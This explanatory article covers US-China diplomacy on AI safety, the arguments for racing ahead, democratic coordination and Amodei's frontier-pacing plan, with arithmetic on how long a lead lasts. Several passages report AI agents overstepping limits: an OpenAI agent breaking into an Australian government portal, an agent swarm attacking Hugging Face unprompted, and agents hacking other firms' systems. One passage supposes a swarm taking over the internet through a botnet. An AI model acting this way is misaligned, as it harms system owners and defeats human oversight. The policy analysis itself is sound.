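# International coordination on AI safety rules, and China's part in any agreed slowdown or monitoring regime

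## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

International coordination on AI safety rules is the effort by governments to align their separate requirements for artificial intelligence (AI), so that developers face comparable duties of testing, reporting and restraint wherever they work. It ranges from shared testing methods to an agreed slowdown, in which several developers or states commit to advancing AI capabilities more slowly than they could. An agreed halt would stop the advance altogether. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and most of it eventually involves China.

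As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the United States, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Opinion on international coordination divides into roughly four camps. One wants the United States to keep its lead and accept no international limits. Another wants democracies to agree on common rules first and then bargain with China from a position of strength. The Chinese government proposes open development under shared global governance. A fourth camp wants the two governments to agree on limits that each can check.

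### Why one country's rules depend on another's

An AI model can do harm far from where it was built. In June 2026, an agent (a model that carries out online tasks by itself) from the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Even the world's strictest testing law in Australia would not have changed how OpenAI tested the agent unless it applied to a company in California. Most of the risks that worry both Washington and Beijing can also cross borders; Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) mentions the hacking of infrastructure and the use of AI to help build bioweapons.

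Competition also makes each country's rules depend on those of its rivals. Safety testing is expensive and, more importantly, slow. A government that requires six months of testing before release may worry that a rival's companies will use those six months to get ahead. If several governments weaken their rules for this reason, the result is a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions or firms lower their standards because each fears losing business or power to a laxer rival. Companies can add to the pressure through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity, or arranging it on paper, so that it falls under weaker rules.

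How hard this is to fix depends on what each government wants most. Suppose two governments each choose between a strict rule and a lax one. If each most wants to be lax while the other is strict, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Being lax is the better choice whatever the other does, so both end up lax, even though both would prefer that both be strict. If each instead fears the technology more than it fears its rival, and so most wants both to be strict, they are in an assurance game. Being strict is then the better choice for either government, as long as it believes the other will be strict too.

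In an assurance game, good information about the other side may be enough to sustain an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side always has a reason to cheat, so an agreement also needs some penalty for cheating. Both require verification, which means checking that a party does what it promised without relying on its word. Much of the disagreement about China is over which game Washington and Beijing are playing, and their own perceptions can change the answer. Steps that one state takes for its own safety can look threatening to another, which responds in kind, a pattern that international relations scholars call a security dilemma.

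The United States and China matter most because they host most of the developers that a rule on frontier AI would have to bind. Both governments describe the two countries as leaders in AI. In May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In November, President Donald Trump portrayed the two as the only leading players, with the United States first, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state outlet. Both governments have an interest in making such claims, but a limit that bound only one country would still leave the other's developers free to carry on.

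### Why monitoring proposals centre on chips

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the computing power used to train and run models. People can copy data and algorithms and send them across a border in minutes. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips, physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, and then power and cool in data centres.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. A run of 10^26 FLOP, on chips that can each perform about 10^15 operations a second but achieve 40% of that in practice, needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips cost close to $900 million. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they draw about 40 megawatts,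 the load of a small town. That much hardware is much harder to hide than an algorithm, which can fit on a memory stick, though how much harder is disputed.

Few firms make the chips, which also helps. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the most advanced lithography machines TSMC uses. Compute monitoring, which tracks where AI chips are and what kind of work they do, could start with these firms. Chip export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced AI chips or the machines that make them to named countries, already rely on the same firms. A government can impose export controls on its own, even against another state's wishes, but monitoring inside China would need China's consent.

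A monitoring regime based on compute would also need to cover chips that China makes for itself. "China makes chips too," Trump told reporters in November, in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Regulators can use compute to oversee the making of a frontier model more easily than what happens to it afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, can pass on part of that model's ability with much less compute than training the original took.

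### The contacts of 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Officials discussed the risks of advanced AI for a day but issued no joint statement. The American side complained of Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained of American restrictions on its technology. The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office.

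In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. The White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting. The commitment is narrow and was probably easy to make, since neither leader showed any sign of wanting a machine to make launch decisions. It includes no way to verify compliance.

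### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May Guo confirmed that the two heads of state had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already announced the dialogue. Neither Guo nor Bessent gave an agenda. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists at Stanford University, referred in its introduction to the "uncertain promise" of the summit's new channels.

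The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, opposite Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The official Chinese account, published as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers the AI talks in one sentence at the end, which says only that they took place. They were the first under the Trump administration, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had said in July that they would be. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, mistakenly called them the two countries' first AI dialogue, though the two had already held AI talks in Geneva.

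Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and each government then published its own text. ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages of both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of" it |
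| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for artificial intelligence and does not mean AI beyond all human ability here. The American and Chinese texts match closely in substance, and this is the only part of the 2026 diplomacy on AI where both governments have put the same commitments in writing.

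But the commitments are thin. An incident channel is a direct line through which two governments warn each other of serious AI incidents, and its value depends on what they must report and how fast. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. She reported that before the summit, the American side had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether that proposal would cover an agent that breaks into a hospital network by accident, or a developer that loses control of a model and regains it an hour later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

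CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The American side also limited the dialogue's scope early on, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's report.

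### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Exchanging testing methods would go beyond the September texts, which promise only an exchange of views. But Bessent described this only as an expectation, and China has published no matching commitment.

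Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen and three days after Washington tightened its chip rules again. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The meeting brought no visible progress on the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, whose scope and operation remained unclear. This is weaker than the September wording, in which they agreed to establish one.

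Some press reports described a larger result. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. No published text from either government is known to contain that phrase, so it is best treated as a press report. The nearest first-hand statement is from Trump, who said of himself and Xi at the White House on 20 November that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", as KJZZ reported. He gave no content, date or method. His tone had clearly changed since the day before, when he told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but he committed only to working out guardrails later, and Xi has not described such a plan in public.

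The understanding on military decisions also rests on one person's account. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both. The broader version would require human involvement when a drone picks its own target, while the narrower one might let the drone act alone if a general had approved the campaign. Centrum.cz also asked whether a human must approve the operation as a whole or each strike.

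No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account includes the general line about human control but names no limits on military systems, Centrum.cz noted. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. That same week, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on reducing nuclear risks, Global Times reported, but the understanding on military AI remained oral. Perhaps the two sides ran out of time, or perhaps Bessent made the conversation sound more definite than it was. The Chinese text is consistent with both explanations.

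It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue has met since September. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" it, but reports from KJZZ, VOA and The Straits Times describe the leaders' meeting and mention no separate session of officials. Neither government has said that it counts the leaders' hour together as the November exchange.

### What the agreements leave out

Set against what an agreed slowdown or a monitoring regime would require, the gaps are large:

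- **Capabilities.** No published term limits what an AI model may be able to do, how much compute a developer may use to train one, or how fast either country may advance.
- **Compute.** Neither government has agreed to declare its chips or data centres to the other, or to let anyone track them.
- **Inspection.** Neither has agreed to admit inspectors, to accept monitoring devices, or to submit its models to the other's tests.

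Under the published terms, neither government would have to notify the other if a laboratory in its country began the largest training run in history. If the resulting model escaped its developer's control, that government might have a duty to call the other, depending on a definition of "incident" that neither side has published. If it didn't call, the other government would have no agreed way to find out about the escape. Berkowitz mentions that some have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is also fair in that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree limits on their strategic missiles until 1972.

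As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The German investor article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) lists AI regulation among the topics for their meeting, along with trade and Taiwan.

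## The case for staying ahead without international limits

The Trump administration wants American companies to develop AI as fast as they can and stay ahead of China, without international limits that could slow them down. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for a global slowdown. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*. On 29 September he told executives at the White House that "you're probably not going to have a second place", IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reported.

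Officials have made the argument in pieces. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI will give the country that leads in it decisive economic and military power.
2. China will not slow down, or will promise to and then cheat.
3. Safety rules cost developers speed.
4. So limits on American developers would hand the lead, and the power that comes with it, to China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the claim about power most often. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing would matter if China pulled away on AI", not even American defences or Israel's Iron Dome missile shield (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). The administration has not always acted as if this were literally true.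 By June it had exempted Nvidia's advanced H200 chip from its ban on sales to China, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*美财长大放厥词*, 2026).

Bessent said of China's intentions, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." He has also accused Chinese developers of theft, telling a House committee in September that distillation is "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. If he is right, that is some evidence of how Chinese companies treat American companies' property, but weaker evidence of how Beijing would treat a treaty.

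The administration argues throughout its policy documents that rules slow development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes many of these documents to attack them. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, calling its requirements "onerous", and issued Executive Order 14179 to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A month later Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries.

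The case against strict domestic rules depends on those rules slowing American developers, while the case against an international limit depends on China refusing it or cheating, because a limit that both countries kept would slow both. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and both countries agree to work at half speed. The gap in ability stays the same size, but Chinese developers now need sixteen months to close it. A ceiling on capabilities is worse for the leader. If the two countries set one at the level American developers have already reached, Chinese developers catch up in eight months, even if nobody cheats. A government that wants to stay ahead therefore has a better reason to refuse ceilings than to refuse speed limits, though Trump refuses both.

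### Global regulators and the leader's norms

Trump made his fullest objection to outside control in his Shenzhen speech against "globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and said that the United States would not let anything "control or stifle" it. Washington had already rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies a year earlier, when Xi was promoting a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

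The word "globalist" suggests a worry about who would govern as well as about speed. Trump did not develop the point, but a possible argument starts from China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which, as Abiri notes, require services to follow "core socialist values". Beijing would have a say in any global regulator, and even Americans who did not care about the race could object to giving it a say over what an AI model may tell them. This is a good objection to a standing world body with broad powers, but a much weaker one to a two-country agreement on, say, the size of training runs, which would need neither a world regulator nor a common view of free speech.

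Bessent argues, more hopefully, that the leading country sets the norms. In May he said that Washington would put American best practices and values into its approach to AI and then "roll those out to the world", and that he doubted China would be discussing AI at all if it were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June he repeated that doubt and concluded that the United States must keep its lead, telling the House committee that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this."

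But a leading country can only export norms that it has and that other governments can read. In early August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clarify how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing the rules.

### What the administration accepts instead

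The nearest thing to a public American standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It fills one page. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems unprompted;
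- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to develop common standards, but none of these commitments is legally binding. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several other executives attended the meeting but did not sign.

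Outside audits would be a real change for companies that mostly test their own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single test method, so each company can presumably choose an auditor it is comfortable with. The auditors report to the company's own board, and a foreign government would learn little from their reports even if every signatory kept its word. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and Trump said he was considering a ten-member oversight committee, but he didn't name members or say how it would work.

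Abroad, the administration accepts warnings and talks, and it signs agreements with friendly governments. Neither the talks nor the agreements slow American developers. The dialogue with China includes no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted. On 15 November the United States and nine partners issued a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reported.

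The "joint guardrails" that Trump mentioned on 20 November would fit this policy if he meant a better hotline for incidents and human control of weapons, but not if he meant limits on what companies may build.

### How long a lead lasts

Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the administration's reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he thinks are false: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight slows developers down, and that arriving first adds more to a country's safety than rushing takes away.

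He relies mostly on Stanford University's AI Index for evidence on whether leads last. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap on a mathematics test fell from 24.3 to 1.6. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

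Abiri's explanation is that AI knowledge is hard to contain. Developers publish many of their models, researchers change jobs, taking their know-how with them, and each level of ability soon becomes cheaper to reach. The price of running a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

Abiri concludes more from these numbers than they support. Scores on a fixed test bunch together as models approach full marks, so a tiny gap on MMLU may mean only that the test has become too easy. More importantly, his figures measure the gap in scores, while a government that fears a decisive moment cares about the gap in months, and even a constant six-month lead would matter to it. The figures also stop in early 2025, and the present gap is disputed. Bessent said in May 2026 that China was "trailing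 substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*, while the Los Angeles Times article describes Chinese models as just as capable by some measures. Abiri does establish that nobody should count on a lead of many years, which is reason enough to reject the plan of winning first and regulating at leisure afterwards.

### Whether oversight slows developers

Most of Abiri's evidence on speed comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40% compared with its usual process. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months after 2012, once the regulator had more money and fixed deadlines.

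Both comparisons are between good regulation and worse regulation, so neither shows that good regulation is faster than none, the alternative the administration's supporters have in mind. A 9.9-month review would also last longer than the eight-month lead imagined earlier. One survey that Abiri offers as early evidence on AI regulation is about investors' views of digital assets.

His Chinese example is more useful, though it supports both sides. Regulators in Beijing held back Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment. This shows, as Abiri argues, that Chinese developers do not work in a "wild west", but also that a mandatory assessment can delay a developer by half a year. He adds that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. The delay therefore seems to range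 from weeks to months depending on how a government runs the assessment, and tests that take three weeks are hard to oppose on grounds of national survival. Abiri grants that bad rules do real harm, and he puts the cost of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 crisis, at over $50 billion a year.

### Whether arriving first makes a country safer

Abiri is most persuasive on security. If capabilities spread within months, a rival country soon gains the capabilities of any dangerous model that a developer rushes out, through theft, imitation or open release. Both countries then face the danger without the defences that oversight would have required. His main examples are checks on orders for synthetic DNA and tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. In the longer term he worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems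 that match or exceed people at strategically important thinking. A country that lost control of such a system might be unable to recover, regardless of who was ahead in the race. A developer can also do damage without a foreign rival. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents hacked into other companies' systems.

The best reply is that even a short lead can matter a great deal if it comes at the right moment. Abiri partly agrees, writing that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence. Something like the first case has already happened. According to The Daily Signal, after a jump in the abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos, the Treasury worked with the eleven largest American banks to patch their vulnerabilities and planned to move on to smaller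 ones. If a hostile state gets an equivalent model six months later, banks will have had that time to protect their customers.

Using a lead in AI to protect banks requires oversight. Someone has to find out what the model can do, tell the banks, and keep it out of the wrong hands while they patch their systems. This means giving up some of the lead for safety, which a government cannot do if it says it can never pause.

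Supporters of racing have another reply, which Abiri takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Once AI systems can improve their own successors, a small head start may compound into a permanent one, while safety discoveries spread to everybody. Abiri answers that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. This answer is weak because none of those technologies designs its own next version. If compounding is real, a few months could decide who gains a permanent lead, and mistakes made in those months would be the hardest to undo. Whether someone supports racing probably depends on how they weigh the danger of falling behind against the danger of making such a mistake.

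Abiri says less about whether China would keep an agreement. His evidence on China concerns rules that Beijing imposes on its own companies for its own reasons and can relax whenever it likes. He also writes that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, is developed inside commercial clouds, where monitoring is extraordinarily difficult. He means this as a warning about racing, and goes on to call for early, verifiable constraints. But the difficulty of monitoring is also one of the better arguments for the policy he attacks, because a government that expects cheating and could not detect it has reason to refuse limits, even if its lead is short.

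## The case for coordinating among democracies first and bargaining from strength

Dario Amodei shares the Trump administration's fear of a Chinese lead in AI, but he would use the American lead differently. In September 2026 he wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger. He argued that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies work to prevent, and that even if nothing went wrong, they could let China dominate democracies militarily (quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*).

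Amodei concludes that American companies should give up some speed for safety, as long as they stay ahead. Companies in democracies would first agree on common limits while export controls held China back. Democratic governments would then bargain with Beijing from strength. The Decoder reported that Amodei's company, Anthropic, filed a draft for a share offering in early June, so he has money at stake.

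### Three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. First, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that same summer without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

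He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had then. Now he believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spend that time on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Training would continue, but more slowly.

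His plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access roughly equal to that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and that OpenAI followed.

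Next, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the "rate of unchecked AI progress". This depends on the evaluators, because a company that holds back for three months wants to know that its rivals are doing the same, and only someone working inside a rival company can see what it has trained but not released. The agreement also depends on governments, since Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.

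Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". A deal with China needs the domestic limits first, because Washington cannot credibly offer to slow American industry until it has some way of doing so. Amodei doesn't insist on this order, though. The two governments agreed on their incident channel before American companies had accepted any common limit on speed.

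This last step would verify compliance with whatever pace the governments had agreed. In outlining it, Amodei mentions "the challenges of verifying compliance" but names no quantity to measure, no inspector and no penalty. He briefly raises a global pause but calls such an agreement "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. For the meantime, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes the more practical recommendation that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures.

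Embedded evaluators could in principle do the same job at a Chinese company, but the Chinese government would have to let them in. Even in America, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, companies have admitted evaluators without giving them the full access of employees, partly to protect intellectual property. A Chinese company would presumably worry more about foreign evaluators than Anthropic does about METR.

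### From promises to legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined an American law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He thinks any federal law should mostly set a minimum that individual states could exceed.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the details. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block any release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable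 new model to improve its future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei would pace the frontier by blocking models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed one large training run by six weeks. Eli Lifland, who models AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that delaying training by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. He expects a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to have a larger effect. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He considers both estimates very uncertain.

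### What a lead can pay for

Bauschard reports that under this plan, developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Suppose American developers are *L* months of normal progress ahead, and Chinese developers continue at normal speed whatever the Americans do. If the Americans slow to a fraction *s* of normal speed, the gap closes by 1 − *s* months every month, so China draws level after *L* / (1 − *s*) months. By then the Americans are *L* months behind where they would otherwise have been.

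Democracies that coordinate can spread a slowdown over a long period, but the total delay cannot exceed their lead, and a delay that long would use up the whole lead. A government that wants to keep a three-month lead can delay by no more than its current lead minus three months.

One estimate of *L* comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and combines many tests into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also estimates a four-month gap for 2026, but that figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, so it leaves out any Chinese model whose weights are not public. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two open-weight Chinese models performed about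 as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On cyber tasks alone, the newer Chinese model GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The true lead is probably somewhat longer than the low figures. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He thinks Chinese labs may be unintentionally tuning their models to the published tests. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, which reports his work, adds that an American government study in May found a similar gap. American companies also often keep their best models in-house for months before release, so ChinaTalk's *If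 US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven. In the autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported signs that the gap was growing to as much as nine months.

A ranking from a single date can mislead. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Bauschard also objects that "lead" means little unless someone specifies the area. China could be behind on the hardest mathematics problems but ahead in the number of factories that use AI, and a war might depend more on the factories.

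Using these figures in the sum raises a subtler problem. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, most estimates measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The sum requires a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. The two are equal only if the follower now progresses as fast as the leader did then. If American progress has sped up since the summer, as Amodei says, Chinese developers without the same boost would need more than seven months to match the last seven months of American progress.

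Six to nine months seems a fair reading of all this. The table uses a wider range.

| American speed | China draws level if the lead is 4 months | If it is 7 months | If it is 10 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete stop | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
| Half speed | After 8 months | After 14 months | After 20 months |
| Three-quarter speed | After 16 months | After 28 months | After 40 months |
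| Total delay bought, at any of these speeds | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |

None of these leads is as long as the year that Amodei treats as a minimum, and a seven-month lead is five months short. The waiting period in his proposed law would fit within a seven-month lead, since Lifland's two to five months would use up roughly 30% to 70% of it. But a country that wants the full year or two needs either a longer lead or China's agreement to slow down too.

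### When the follower copies

The calculation assumed that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed, but they might slow too, because many of them learn from American models.

Distillation lets Chinese firms skip some of the most expensive work. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

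ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese labs. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs gain even more from following, because they can also buy last year's training data cheaply and read about techniques that others have already shown to work.

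If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would soon have nothing new to copy. They could reach the frontier by copying, but to pass it they would have to rely on their own research and chips. IFP estimates that with those alone they would be 13 months behind. China might therefore need 6.5 to 13 months to overtake, depending on how much its gains from copying helped it go further. Epoch AI says that copying mainly helps a lab catch up, but that a lab that has caught up can more easily leapfrog the leader later.

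Some Chinese developers share this view of copying. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to one Chinese account of his reasoning, in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap with those companies and would make it hard to overtake them.

American companies are now trying to stop distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If this lasts, the lead should grow towards 13 months. But Chinese developers would then depend less on American progress, so they would slow down less when American companies did. Amodei therefore cannot count on both a longer lead and Chinese developers who slow down when American ones do. On IFP's figures, neither blocking distillation nor tolerating it gets him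 much beyond a year.

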